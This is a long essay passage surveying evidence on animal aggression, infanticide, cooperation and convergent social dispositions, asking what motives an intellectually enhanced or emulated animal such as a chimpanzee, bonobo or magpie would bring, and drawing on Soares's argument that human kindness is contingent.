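Another field study found more physical aggression in male chimpanzees, so the difference may depend on which communities researchers study. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, compared 22 zoo groups and found no overall difference in aggression between the species, but large differences between groups of the same species. Zoos have no neighbouring groups to raid, so these results provide little evidence about killing.

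Frequent squabbling does not seem to lead to killing. *Origins of violence*, a comparison of primate species, found that different kinds of lethal aggression tended to evolve together, whereas milder aggression evolved separately. Brian Hare, who helped to develop the self-domestication hypothesis, admitted to Zimmer (2024) that it needs refinement, but added, "Chimpanzees murder, and bonobos don't." For humans facing an enhanced ape, whether its species kills its own kind matters much more than how often it squabbles.

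### Infanticide

In *The evolution of infanticide by males in mammalian societies*, Lukas and Huchard (2014) found reports of males killing infants in 119 of 260 mammal species. This figure doesn't measure how often it happens in each species.

A nursing mother usually does not conceive, so a male can gain from killing an infant that is not his own. The mother may then become fertile sooner and have his offspring. He gains only if she can breed again soon. Accordingly, infanticide occurred in 28% of species that breed once a year and in 76% of the others. It was most common in species that live in stable groups of both sexes (66%) and least common in those that live in pairs (18%). Where it occurred, a few males usually fathered most of the young but kept their position for only a short time, so a male who waited for females to wean their infants might lose his chance to breed.

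The animal that kills need not know any of this. Glenn Perrigo and his colleagues reported in 1990 that male mice, which often kill pups, largely stop doing so about three weeks after mating, when their own young would be due. By changing the length of the artificial day, they showed that the timing depended on how many days and nights had passed. The same male can go from killing pups to caring for them without working out which ones are his. An enhanced mouse would presumably understand why it had these urges, but that understanding would not remove them.

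Females kill infants too, even in species that share the care of their young. Among marmosets, which readily fed their companions, a breeding female sometimes kills the infants of another female in her group. Meerkats do the same. Cooperative breeding may make an animal generous, but it also gives a mother a reason to kill infants that compete with hers for helpers.

Evolution can also undo infanticide. Lukas and Huchard found that it tended to disappear in lineages where females mated with many males, probably because a male then risked killing his own offspring. This may partly explain why male bonobos do not kill infants. But the protection depends on the chance that the male is the infant's father, so it would not extend to human infants.

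### Coercion among dolphins and killing among siblings

Male bottlenose dolphins at Shark Bay in Western Australia cooperate to control females. Richard Connor, Rachel Smolker and Andrew Richards reported in 1992 that two or three males herd a female for periods of minutes to weeks. The males make popping sounds that get her to stay close, and may chase, hit or bite her if she tries to leave. Some males keep the same allies for decades, and several teams may work together to take a female from other males.

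In 2021 Stephanie King and her colleagues played male dolphins the whistles of other males they knew. The dolphins responded most strongly to males who had consistently helped them in contests over females, including some they were not especially close to. This loyalty to allies is one of the more impressive social traits in any animal, but males at Shark Bay use it largely to coerce females. An enhanced male dolphin might value friendship deeply and still see nothing wrong with coercing females.

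Nazca boobies, seabirds of the eastern Pacific, often lay two eggs but almost never raise two chicks. The older chick pushes the younger out of the nest within days of its hatching, and the parents let it die. David Anderson's experiments in the Galápagos indicated that the second egg is insurance, since parents with two eggs are more likely to end up with a living chick.

This behaviour depends partly on the parents. Lynn Lougheed and Anderson swapped chicks between Nazca boobies and blue-footed boobies, a related species in which both chicks often survive. They reported in 1999 that older chicks were less likely to kill their nest-mates when blue-footed parents raised them. So the right upbringing can weaken even a very strong disposition.

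### Humans on the same scale

In 2016 José María Gómez and his colleagues estimated how violent humans would be expected to be, given our place among the mammals. They collected records of more than four million deaths from 1,024 species and calculated the percentage of deaths in each species that were caused by its own members, including infanticide. Closely related species tended to have similar percentages, so the researchers could use the mammals' evolutionary tree to estimate a percentage for the first humans from those of their relatives.

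The result was about 2%, roughly six times the mammal average of 0.3%. Archaeological evidence from early human societies gave a similar figure. The percentage was far higher in some later periods and is lower in most modern states. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime counted about 458,000 homicides worldwide in 2021, excluding war deaths, or roughly 0.7% of all deaths.

The anthropologist Polly Wiessner objected that the study mixed very different kinds of violence and that the evidence for prehistory was of uneven quality. Richard Wrangham, one of Wilson's co-authors, thought it understated how unusual humans are. He argued that most killing among mammals is infanticide and that few species kill adults as often as humans do. Meerkats had the highest rate of lethal violence in the study, with about 19% of deaths caused by other meerkats, but many of the victims are pups.

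The estimate also can't separate inherited dispositions from circumstances, because related species often live in similar groups. It does suggest that an enhanced human would not start out unusually gentle for a mammal. But levels of violence have changed greatly over human history, which shows that violence depends heavily on institutions, and no institution would constrain a sole ruler.

### Would an elephant be safer?

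In an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one participant proposed that elephants might be safer to emulate than humans. The participant argued that part of the danger in a human upload comes from our past as hunters and warriors, whereas elephants are intelligent, eat only plants and do not make war. Somebody replied that elephants kill hundreds or even thousands of people a year and that no more than 30,000 elephants are alive, so the average elephant kills far more people than the average human does.

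The death toll in the reply is plausible. The Indian government recorded 628 deaths from elephant attacks in 2023, and Sri Lanka has recently had more than 100 a year. But the population figure of 30,000 is about fifteen times too low. The International Union for Conservation of Nature estimated in 2016 that Africa had about 415,000 elephants, and Asia has another 40,000 to 50,000. The reply's figure would be about right for India alone, where a 2017 census counted just under 30,000 and a newer DNA-based estimate gives about 22,400.

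There is no complete count of deaths in Africa, but suppose that elephants kill 1,000 people a year worldwide. That is about 215 deaths a year for every 100,000 elephants, whereas humans commit about six homicides a year for every 100,000 people. The elephant rate is nearly 40 times the human rate, so the reply still holds after the correction. In India, where elephants and farmers live close together, the ratio is more than 300.

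However, this compares how often elephants kill another species with how often humans kill their own. Humans slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, or about ten per person. The average elephant is therefore much less dangerous to other species than the average human, which supports the original proposal.

Plant-eating animals can still be violent. Mountain gorillas live almost entirely on plants, yet males kill infants and groups have attacked lone outsiders. Every whale species eats other animals, although the participant also suggested some whales as animals that do not hunt.

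An elephant's upbringing matters as well. In the 1990s, young male elephants in Pilanesberg, a South African park, killed more than 40 rhinoceroses. The elephants had been orphaned by culls elsewhere and had grown up without older males. Rob Slotow and his colleagues reported in 2000 that the killing stopped after the park brought in six adult bulls. A single emulated elephant would have no older bulls to restrain it.

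The proposal removes one reason for harming people, since elephants don't eat meat. But elephants usually kill people where the two compete for land and crops. A superintelligent elephant that wanted more forest for its family would still have a reason to clear away farms.

### Kindness and hostility from the same source

Parochial concern is kindness towards one's own group combined with indifference or hostility towards outsiders. The same process of selection can produce both the kindness and the hostility, so the hostility may not be a separate flaw that enhancement could remove.

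Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles used a 2007 computer model of early human groups to show how altruism and hostility towards outsiders could evolve together. Each simulated person was either altruistic or selfish, and either hostile or tolerant towards outsiders. Altruists helped their group at a loss to themselves, so selfish members did better. Hostile people missed out on peaceful exchange with other groups, and those who were also altruistic risked dying in wars. Neither trait was likely to spread alone. But groups with many people who had both traits tended to win wars and take over the losers' territory, which allowed the traits to spread together. The simulated populations mostly ended up either altruistic, hostile and often at war, or selfish, tolerant and at peace.

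The model requires frequent, deadly conflict between groups, and researchers disagree about whether early humans had that much of it. The evidence from chimpanzees at Ngogo fits the general idea fairly well. Males there did nearly all the killing, and they shared in the benefits because they fathered all the group's infants.

Bonding and conflict may involve some of the same biology. Liran Samuni and her colleagues reported in 2017 that wild chimpanzees had higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone linked to grooming and food sharing, just before and during conflicts with neighbours. In a 2021 experiment, James Brooks and his colleagues played the calls of strangers to captive chimpanzees. The captive chimpanzees stayed closer together and competed less over food than they did after hearing crows.

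But kindness within a group does not always depend on hostility to outsiders. Samuni and Martin Surbeck reported in 2023 that the bonobos who cooperated most within their own group were also more likely to cooperate with other groups. In experiments that Jingzhi Tan and Hare published in 2013, bonobos gave up some of their food to be with a stranger, and often let the stranger in before a group-mate. They did not share when no contact was possible, so they may mainly have wanted company, though that is still a much better starting point than wanting to drive strangers away.

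Humans are outsiders to every other species, but not necessarily enemies. Chimpanzees and gorillas in Congo's Goualougo Triangle have fed side by side for years, and their young sometimes play together. But in 2019, chimpanzees at Loango in Gabon attacked gorillas twice, and a gorilla infant died each time. Competition for food may explain the difference. The chimpanzees that Warneken and colleagues tested handed sticks to people they hardly knew, but those people were no threat and wanted nothing the chimpanzees needed.

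A superintelligent chimpanzee might want the land that humans live on, and we could not make attacking us dangerous for it. Wilson and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees kill to remove rivals "when the costs of killing are low". Wild chimpanzees can rarely kill at so little risk, because their neighbours usually have allies nearby, but an all-powerful one always could. Unless reflection led it to care about outsiders, people would have to rely on it having no use for their land or seeing them as part of its group. Scientists might encourage it to see them that way by raising it among humans, but the Central chimpanzees at Ngogo had grown up alongside some of those who later killed them.

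## Which of these dispositions should any evolved mind be expected to have?

Animals are kind and cruel to one another largely because such behaviour helped their ancestors leave descendants. If evolution tends to produce the same motives wherever animals live together, an enhanced raven or dolphin would probably start with some motives that humans recognise, and an intelligent alien might too. If human kindness depended on an unusual series of events, we have less reason to expect it in other species.

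### How helping evolves

An animal that gives food away has less for itself and its young, so animals that only take will normally leave more descendants. The takers can eventually replace the helpers completely, even though a population of takers does worse than a population of helpers. Biologists have found several ways helping can survive anyway.

The best-known reason that helping evolves is kinship. Relatives carry many of the same genes, so a gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because they may carry copies of it. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out that such help spreads if *r* × *b* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses and *b* is the number the recipient gains. This is now called Hamilton's rule. The relatedness *r* is the chance that the two share a particular gene by descent. It is 1/2 for full siblings, so a sibling must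 gain more than two offspring for each one the helper loses. For first cousins it is 1/8, so the cousin must gain more than eight.

Alan Krakauer tested Hamilton's rule on wild turkeys in California in 2005. Male turkeys often court females together, although only the dominant male mates. The helpers' relatedness to him averaged 0.42. A dominant male with helpers fathered about 6.1 more young than a male courting alone, and a helper gave up the 0.9 young he could have expected to father on his own. Multiplying 6.1 by 0.42 gives about 2.6, well above 0.9, so a helper passed on more of his genes by helping than he would have by courting alone.

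Some biologists think the rule explains less than its supporters believe. *Cultural Evolution*, a set of course notes, describes a 2010 paper in which Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward Wilson argued that the rule is equivalent to ordinary population genetics and sometimes gives less insight. The dispute is mostly about which mathematics is best, and both sides accept that animals often favour their relatives.

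Kinship cannot explain help between unrelated animals. In 1971 Robert Trivers proposed reciprocity, in which an animal helps a partner that is likely to return the favour. Suppose the giver of a favour loses 1 and the receiver gains 3. Two animals that always help each other gain 2 each per meeting. A cheat gains 3 at the first meeting and nothing afterwards, because its partner stops helping. If each meeting has an even chance of being followed by another, the animals meet twice on average, so helping brings 4 and cheating 3. If the chance is only one in four, helping brings about 2.7, less than cheating. In general, reciprocity can last if the chance of meeting again exceeds the giver's loss divided by the receiver's gain, which is one third here.

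Reciprocity works better if animals sometimes forgive. Two partners that each copy the other's last move can keep retaliating for a long time after a single mistake. They can avoid this by sometimes helping a partner that has just failed to help. With the same costs and benefits, they can forgive up to two-thirds of the time.

A vampire bat can starve after two or three nights without blood, and well-fed bats regurgitate some of theirs for hungry companions. Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson reported in 2013 that about two-thirds of the pairs that shared food were unrelated. The amount of food a bat had received from a companion was a far better predictor than kinship of how much it gave in return.

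It is harder to explain how reciprocity starts, because a single reciprocator among cheats would only lose by helping. A commenter on the online post *The curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment* draws on the philosopher Brian Skyrms for an answer. Young animals often settle near where they were born, so helpers tend to live among other helpers and meet the same neighbours repeatedly. The commenter therefore expects some friendliness to be common among animals, mixed with plenty of unfriendliness.

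Partner choice is another route, in which animals leave bad partners for better ones. Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish, but they prefer to bite off the mucus. Redouan Bshary and his colleagues found that larger fish with several cleaners to choose from tend to leave one that bites them or makes them wait. Cleaners often serve these fish before the ones that have nowhere else to go. A cleaner can therefore behave well without caring about the fish it cleans, and it has less reason to behave well when that fish has no other cleaner to go to.

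Finally, an animal may help a companion because it needs that companion to stay alive. Gilbert Roberts showed in 2005 that this works like Hamilton's rule, with the helper's stake in the other's welfare in place of relatedness. If a quarter of the companion's gain comes back to the helper, helping is worthwhile only when the companion gains more than four times what the helper loses. In several ant species, unrelated queens start a nest together because a lone queen is less likely to succeed. Once the first workers emerge and the nest is secure, the queens often fight until only one is left.

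Competition between groups can also favour helping. In a simple model with 20 groups of at most ten members, helping spreads if the recipient gains more than one and a half times what the helper loses.

Hamilton's rule doesn't depend on what the helper feels. It applies to a mother rat, which may be attached to her pups, and to a worker ant, which may only be following scents. The theory therefore gives us good reason to expect cooperation wherever animals live together, but much less reason to expect affection.

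### Convergence between birds and primates

Two species that share a disposition provide two examples of its evolution only if it evolved separately in each, rather than being inherited from a common ancestor. This is why corvids are important for the comparison with humans. Their lineage split from that of mammals about 320 million years ago, according to *Time in mind*, a 2026 review.

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals was probably a small, lizard-like animal. Nobody knows how it treated its young, but most living reptiles do little for theirs after the eggs hatch. Around 90% of bird species form pairs to breed, compared with about 9% of mammals, so the pair bonds of ravens and gibbons almost certainly evolved separately. *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* similarly attributes the birds' primate-like performance in many intelligence tests to convergent evolution.

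Shared care of the young has evolved many times. Horn and colleagues report that about 40% of corvid species, from several separate branches, are cooperative breeders. Some helpers are unrelated to the chicks and may help so that the breeding pair lets them stay. Burkart and colleagues put the figure at 15–25% for all birds but only 2.5–3% for mammals, partly because mammals feed their young on milk, which only mothers produce. How often shared care evolves therefore depends partly on how a species feeds its young.

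*Animal empathy reconsidered* (Newen, Griem and colleagues, 2026) compares empathy in apes, rodents, corvids and canids (dogs and wolves). It scores each group from 0 to 4 on five dimensions, such as how well the animals register another's feelings and how flexibly they behave. Corvids and canids had rather similar profiles, which the paper attributes to convergent evolution between social species.

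The scores are fairly crude, however. Rats and humans both score the maximum 4 for consolation, and the corvid profile combines results from ravens, crows and jays. Newen and colleagues also treat flexible behaviour as part of empathy, so two species can have similar profiles partly because both are clever.

*Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* goes further and lists grief, altruism, play, envy and compassion among the ape-like traits that elephants, whales and some birds evolved independently. The claim is reasonable for play but much too strong for envy, and most of the evidence for grief and compassion is ambiguous.

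A more basic objection to counting these cases as independent is that birds and mammals inherited much of the same brain chemistry. Lauren O'Connell and Hans Hofmann compared 88 vertebrate species in 2012 and found that the brain regions involved in social behaviour and reward have changed little in 450 million years. Birds have mesotocin, a close counterpart of oxytocin. When Juan Duque and his colleagues gave pinyon jays a high dose of it in 2018, the jays more often chose an option that also fed a neighbour. So corvids and primates may have evolved similar bonds because they inherited similar brain regions and hormones.

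But animals with the same brain chemicals can behave very differently. Prairie voles and meadow voles are closely related and both have oxytocin, but prairie voles form pairs and meadow voles mostly do not. In 2023 a team led by Devanand Manoli reported that prairie voles genetically altered to lack oxytocin receptors still formed pair bonds, so even in this species oxytocin is less decisive than researchers had thought.

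The objection therefore weakens the case for expecting bonds in enhanced animals less than it does for aliens, which might have no such chemistry. An enhanced raven would inherit the vertebrate system whether or not it would have evolved twice.

### Which dispositions recur?

The table grades the evidence that at least some species in each lineage have each disposition. Most of this evidence comes from the experiments and field studies described in the sections from "Do animals help one another when they gain nothing by it?" onwards. "Strong" means many studies or undisputed observations agree. "Moderate" means there are good studies, but they covered few animals or leave real doubt about motives. "Weak" means the evidence is slight or disputed.

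| Disposition | Apes | Monkeys | Corvids | Parrots | Rodents | Social insects | Octopuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care of young | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong, but only for eggs |
| Bonds with particular individuals | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak | None known |
| Helping non-kin | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | None known |
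| Objection to unequal shares | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Untested | Untested |
| Play | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Hostility to outsiders | Strong | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Lives alone |

The seven columns provide fewer than seven independent cases, because apes, monkeys and rodents are all mammals, and corvids and parrots are fairly closely related birds. Researchers also tend to study species that seem clever or sociable, which makes social dispositions look more common than they are.

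Care of the young is the safest prediction, at least for animals whose young need help. *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* notes that animals other than the mother may also bring the young food, carry them, babysit or incubate eggs. Hostility to outsiders is nearly as widespread as parental care. A social animal is more likely to be hostile to outsiders than to help unrelated companions.

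The case for convergence is weakest for fairness. Ritov and colleagues suggest that other animals may divide food by dominance, which settles who eats first without anyone comparing shares. In the studies they pooled, African greys and three species of macaw did not object to unequal treatment, and Goffin's cockatoos objected only when their partner had worked less for the same reward.

Octopuses are a reason not to assume that intelligence requires a social life. *Time in mind* reports that cuttlefish, which are relatives of octopuses, can remember where and under what conditions they learned something. Yet a typical octopus mother guards her eggs without eating and dies around the time they hatch, so she doesn't raise her young. In 2018 Eric Edsinger and Gül Dölen gave octopuses MDMA, a drug that makes people more sociable, and the animals spent more time near another octopus. They tested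 only a few animals, but apparently an octopus can have some of the chemistry for sociability and still live alone.

Aliens with a civilisation are a poor guide to what we can expect of an enhanced animal. An alien species that built spaceships would almost certainly have had to cooperate and teach its young, so it is likely to have at least some social motives. An enhanced octopus would get its intelligence from human engineers and might never have had a companion.

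### Darwin's hive-bees

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience if it became about as intelligent as humans. He gave the example of swallows that leave their last chicks to die in the nest in autumn, when the urge to migrate is briefly stronger than the urge to care for them. A swallow that could remember what it had done would feel remorse once it arrived, because the urge to travel would have gone while its attachment to its young remained.

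But Darwin did not expect every conscience to be the same. He wrote that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of stopping them. Worker bees do drive the males out in autumn, when the colony no longer needs them, and a young queen stings her rivals to death.

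Hamilton's rule also explains why worker honeybees destroy each other's eggs, a practice that would seem strange to us. Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Because of the way bees inherit genes, a worker's relatedness is 1/4 to the queen's sons, 3/8 to the sons of a full sister and 1/8 to the sons of a half-sister. Honeybee queens typically mate with a dozen or more males, so most workers in a hive are half-sisters. A worker therefore passes on more of her genes if the queen produces the males than if other workers do. Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher reported in 1989 that workers destroy nearly all the eggs other workers lay, so a bee with a conscience might think it wrong for her sister to have children.

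The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied in 1872 that a superior bee "would aspire to a milder solution of the population question", assuming that better reasoning would soften its morals. Darwin quoted this remark in his second edition but doubted it, because many human societies had limited their numbers by killing infant girls. His objection is fair, although people in many of those societies later condemned the practice.

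Some mammals live much like bees. Naked mole-rats live in colonies of dozens or hundreds, in which normally one female breeds while the others dig, find food and look after her pups. They often attack mole-rats from other colonies. Female meerkats sometimes kill other females' pups, and an enhanced meerkat could be devoted to its society and still believe that mothers have a duty to do this.

### Is broad kindness an accident?

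Darwin's bees are loyal to their hive, but humans sometimes care about people they'll never meet and about other species. Humans would need this kind of concern from an enhanced animal. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from AI, thinks it came about largely by accident. *Niceness is unnatural* (Soares, 2022) is mainly about AI, but much of its reasoning concerns evolution in general.

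On his account, kindness evolved because it helped our ancestors form alliances and so have more children. An animal could get the same benefits in other ways, such as having a long record of honesty or being easy for others to read. Even if a species did come to care about its partners' goals, it could differ greatly from humans in how much it cares, how long its patience lasts, and what it regards as cheating. These differences might produce something that humans wouldn't recognise as kindness.

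Soares has also suggested that three conditions made human concern so broad. Our ancestors depended on individuals outside their families. They were not clever enough to calculate how each favour would affect their number of descendants, so they relied on general feelings of goodwill. And they changed too quickly for natural selection to narrow those feelings to the cases where goodwill led to more descendants.

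*Human Values Are Contingent*, from the online supplement to the 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, adds an account of empathy. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and their brains worked in much the same way, so each could imagine being in a companion's place and use its own reactions as a guide. These imagined reactions were not fully separate from the ancestor's own feelings, which is why we wince when somebody else drops a rock on their toe.

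In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens whose brains were better at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. These aliens might have evolved exact instincts about kinship, treating a relative that shares half their genes very differently from one that shares an eighth, and might never have developed a warmth that could extend to anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would be sad but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us.

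The account of empathy seems right about the advantage of having similar brains, but this advantage is not limited to primates, since every social animal lives mostly among animals with brains like its own. In 2019 Maria Carrillo and her colleagues found neurons in rats that respond both to the rat's own pain and to the sight of another rat getting a shock. In the same year, Jessie Adriaense and her colleagues had ravens watch a companion react to disappointing food that the observers could not see. The observers then became more hesitant about a box that might or might not contain food, as if the other bird's mood had affected them. According to the supplement, the roots of empathy may be much older than primates, and these experiments suggest that they are.

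The role of limited intelligence is harder to test. *To Merge or not* ranks marmosets as more cooperative than capuchins or macaques, although marmosets have the smallest brains of the three. *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* adds that marmosets and their close relatives have small brains even for their size. This fits Soares's suggestion that calculation would crowd out goodwill. But there is no clear trend across birds. Azure-winged magpies and rooks are both clever corvids, and only the magpies gave generously. None of these animals can work out what a favour is worth in descendants, so they can't show what would happen in a species that could.

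Exact instincts about kinship do not seem to require mathematical ability. Warren Holmes and Paul Sherman found in 1982 that female Belding's ground squirrels were friendlier to their full sisters than to half-sisters from the same litter, probably because they could smell the difference. If squirrels can have such instincts, humans could presumably have evolved them too, so our ancestors' lack of mathematical ability doesn't explain why we don't have them. Perhaps unrelated allies were too valuable to treat much worse than family.

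Selection might not have narrowed our concern even if it had had more time. After millions of years of selection, vampire bats still feed companions that are not their relatives, apparently because they get fed in return. Brucks and colleagues found that parrots gave more food to unrelated birds than to relatives, although captive birds with few potential mates may be a special case. Concern for non-relatives can therefore last as long as it benefits those who show it. The harder case is concern for those who can never return the benefit, which is the position humans would be in with an all-powerful chimpanzee.

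There are a few hints of such concern in other animals. Bonobos sometimes share food with strangers. In 2017, Robert Pitman and his colleagues reviewed 115 encounters between humpback whales and orcas, and found that humpbacks often harass orcas that are hunting. In 89% of the hunts they interfered with, the prey was another species, such as a seal. The researchers think humpbacks respond to the sound of orcas attacking before they know what the prey is. This response probably evolved because it protects humpback calves. A crude trigger can evidently extend help far beyond the animals it evolved to protect, as Soares thinks happened with human goodwill, but it also means the whales may not care about seals at all.

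In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also give a cultural reason for doubt. They point out that Christian belief in the equality of souls helped end slavery, and suspect that without such a history people might not have come to care about everyone. However, the followers of Mozi in ancient China argued for impartial concern for all people centuries before Christianity, and Buddhists and Stoics also taught versions of it. So humans have arrived at the idea several times, but all of these cases involve human brains.

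Soares's conclusion has other critics. *What are the best arguments for against AIs being slightly* reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks it plausible that even an AI would be somewhat nice to humans, as humans are to animals. A commenter on Soares's essay *Niceness is unnatural* argued that the title should have called niceness contingent rather than unnatural, because kindness occurs "often and reliably in nature".

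The commenter is right about kindness to relatives, mates and companions, which has evolved repeatedly in both birds and mammals. Soares's argument is more persuasive about impartial concern for strangers and other species, for which there is hardly any evidence of convergent evolution. The two positions are compatible, and together they suggest that most social animals would start out caring about those close to them but would have no particular reason to care about humans.

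For an actual animal, however, we don't have to rely on what evolution usually produces. Another commenter on Soares's essay noted that the accidents behind human kindness stop mattering once we can examine the mind that resulted. Bonobos may have become friendly to strangers through a series of events that would rarely happen again, but scientists could still choose to enhance a bonobo.

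## What would enhancement change in an animal's motives?

Starting with a friendly bonobo would help only if its friendliness survived the enhancement. Nobody has made an animal as clever as a person, but scientists have put human genes into monkeys, bred foxes for friendliness, simulated a fly's brain and taught apes to communicate with symbols. This work gives some idea of which motives each method would leave unchanged.

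### Altered genes

The gene MCPH1 helps control brain growth, and people with damaged copies have unusually small brains. In *Transgenic rhesus monkeys carrying the human MCPH1 gene copies show human-like neoteny* (2019), Shi, Luo and colleagues used a virus to add the human version to rhesus monkey embryos. Of the eight monkeys in the first generation, five lived past infancy. Their brains grew no larger than those of other monkeys but matured more slowly, as human brains do. The amount of grey matter in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, peaked about 164 days late.

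In a memory test, the monkeys saw a coloured shape and had to pick it out again after a delay of up to 32 seconds. Those with the human gene did better and responded faster. Shi and colleagues also compared four of them with four ordinary monkeys on nine measures of everyday behaviour, such as feeding, sleeping and self-grooming, and found no difference. None of the nine involved another monkey, so the comparison could have missed a change in how the monkeys treated companions or strangers. With only four animals in each group, it would also have missed anything but a large change.

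Marmosets would be a better test of social motives, since they readily feed their companions. In 2020 Michael Heide and his colleagues gave marmoset fetuses another human gene, ARHGAP11B. According to *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly*, the fetuses' cortex grew larger and began to fold at a stage when it is normally smooth. The researchers ended the pregnancies because they could not predict how the gene would affect the animals after birth. So nobody knows whether a marmoset with a larger cortex would still feed others.

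Mice with the gene ARHGAP11B have grown to adulthood with a larger cortex and better cognitive abilities, according to *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*. Lei Xing and colleagues, who bred them, also reported in 2021 that the mice were less anxious than ordinary mice. A less anxious animal might be friendlier to strangers or quicker to attack them, so a gene that enlarges the cortex may also change social motives.

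Making an ape superintelligent would presumably require changing many genes. Wu (2019), in *After many a summer dies the swan*, asks how many replacements would turn a chimpanzee into something that could ride the subway without causing panic, and points out that we cannot find the number by comparing genomes. Many genes act in several parts of the brain, so each change could accidentally alter fear, attachment or aggression. Hunger and sexual desire would probably be at less risk, because they depend heavily on regions deep in the brain that engineers would have less reason to touch.

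### Selective breeding

In 1959 the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for friendliness to people, starting with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that only foxes that behaved affectionately towards an experimenter, for example by whining and wagging their tails, could breed. These were about 5% of the males and 20% of the females in each generation. Most of the original foxes had been aggressive or afraid when people approached, but *Human Social Evolution* reports that after several generations the foxes sought contact.

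According to *Being a Dog*, the founders were not really wild, because they came from Canadian stock that farmers had already bred for docility over more than 50 generations. Belyaev's team also reported floppy ears, curly tails and shorter snouts, as if these came with tameness. *Fear and Foxes* calls the evidence for such a package of traits problematic, and *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* proposes a different cause for it. These criticisms make the experiment a weaker model of domestication, but they cast little doubt on the change in the foxes' behaviour.

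Breeders who wanted an enhanced animal would select for intelligence instead, and this can alter motives too. By 1940 the psychologist Robert Tryon had bred one line of rats that made few errors in a maze and another that made many. When L. V. Searle gave rats from both lines a range of other tests in 1949, the good maze-runners were keener on food and less afraid of the maze's mechanical parts, but they were not generally better learners. Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues bred guppies directly for brain size, and reported in 2014 that the large-brained fish explored more and had a weaker hormonal response to stress. Breeding for intelligence might therefore unintentionally produce a bolder or greedier animal.

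### Brain emulation

A perfect emulation would start with every motive the original animal had, so in theory it is the best way to preserve a bonobo's friendliness. But researchers are still working on flies. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems presented a simulated fruit fly that walks and grooms itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that the software copies the wiring of 139,255 neurons from a real fly and uses the simulated neurons' activity to move a virtual body. The simulated fly cannot form memories, because the model has no rules for changing its connections.

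A map of a male fly's nervous system came out in September 2026, and people online soon used it to make virtual flies that played video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, stresses that nobody has uploaded a fly and that most of these demonstrations do not run the full loop from sensation to movement. Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected the wiring of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very realistically, so lifelike behaviour does not show that a simulation reproduces the animal's nervous system. An emulated chimpanzee might groom its keeper just as the original did, but for entirely different reasons.

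No one has yet recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The report suggests that faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, could arrive within the decade. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a chimpanzee has roughly 400 times as many as a mouse.

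A wiring map also leaves out most of what the body does. Hormones from the ovaries, gut and other organs influence hunger, sexual desire and care of the young, so engineers would have to simulate these hormones too or risk weakening those motives. Speeding up the emulation could leave an animal still wanting company but with nobody able to provide it. If a bonobo's mind ran a thousand times faster than normal, waiting one second for a companion to respond would feel like about 17 minutes.

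Expanding the brain is harder to assess. New cortex would let the animal form concepts it never had, and its old motives would somehow have to connect to them.

### What is the concern for?

Many animals help in response to simple cues. Cuckoos exploit this by laying their eggs in other birds' nests. A single cuckoo chick sounds like a whole brood of reed warblers, so the warblers bring it as much food as they would bring a brood. In 1998 Nick Davies and his colleagues put a lone blackbird chick in a reed warbler's nest and played cuckoo calls beside it, and the warblers brought it more food.

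A superintelligent magpie would know that a cuckoo was not its chick. But this would not tell it whether to stop feeding the cuckoo, because that depends on what it wants. Its urge to feed its group could turn into any of these wishes:

| What the magpie wants | What it might do with great power | What this would mean for hungry people |
|---|---|---|
| Open beaks to fill | Build millions of machines that gape and swallow | The machines would get the food |
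| Its own flock to prosper | Turn farmland into magpie habitat | They would be rivals for the land |
| All who are hungry to eat | Feed every hungry creature | They would eat |

All three fit how magpies behaved in the seesaw experiment, because every beak there belonged to a hungry member of their own group. The birds seldom landed when a net covered the food, so they apparently wanted it to be eaten, but a machine that swallowed the food could also satisfy that desire.

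Steven Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) proposes how brains connect innate urges to what they learn. On this account, an animal stores its knowledge of the world in regions that learn from experience, mainly the cortex. Its innate drives come from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which can detect only certain shapes, sounds and smells and have no concept of a hungry companion. When one of these detectors triggers a reaction, the brain learns which thoughts went with it, and later those thoughts can trigger the reaction by themselves. This is why people get nervous when they are told there is a spider behind them.

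Byrnes thinks that nearly all animals have innate detectors for members of their own species. He proposes that humans, and perhaps rats, also have a circuit that makes another individual's pleasure feel good if the brain classes that individual as a friend, and bad if it classes them as an enemy. He is confident about the detectors and the learning but regards this circuit as much more speculative. The theory is mainly about mammals. Magpies lack a layered cortex like ours, although the deeper brain regions that control social behaviour are similar.

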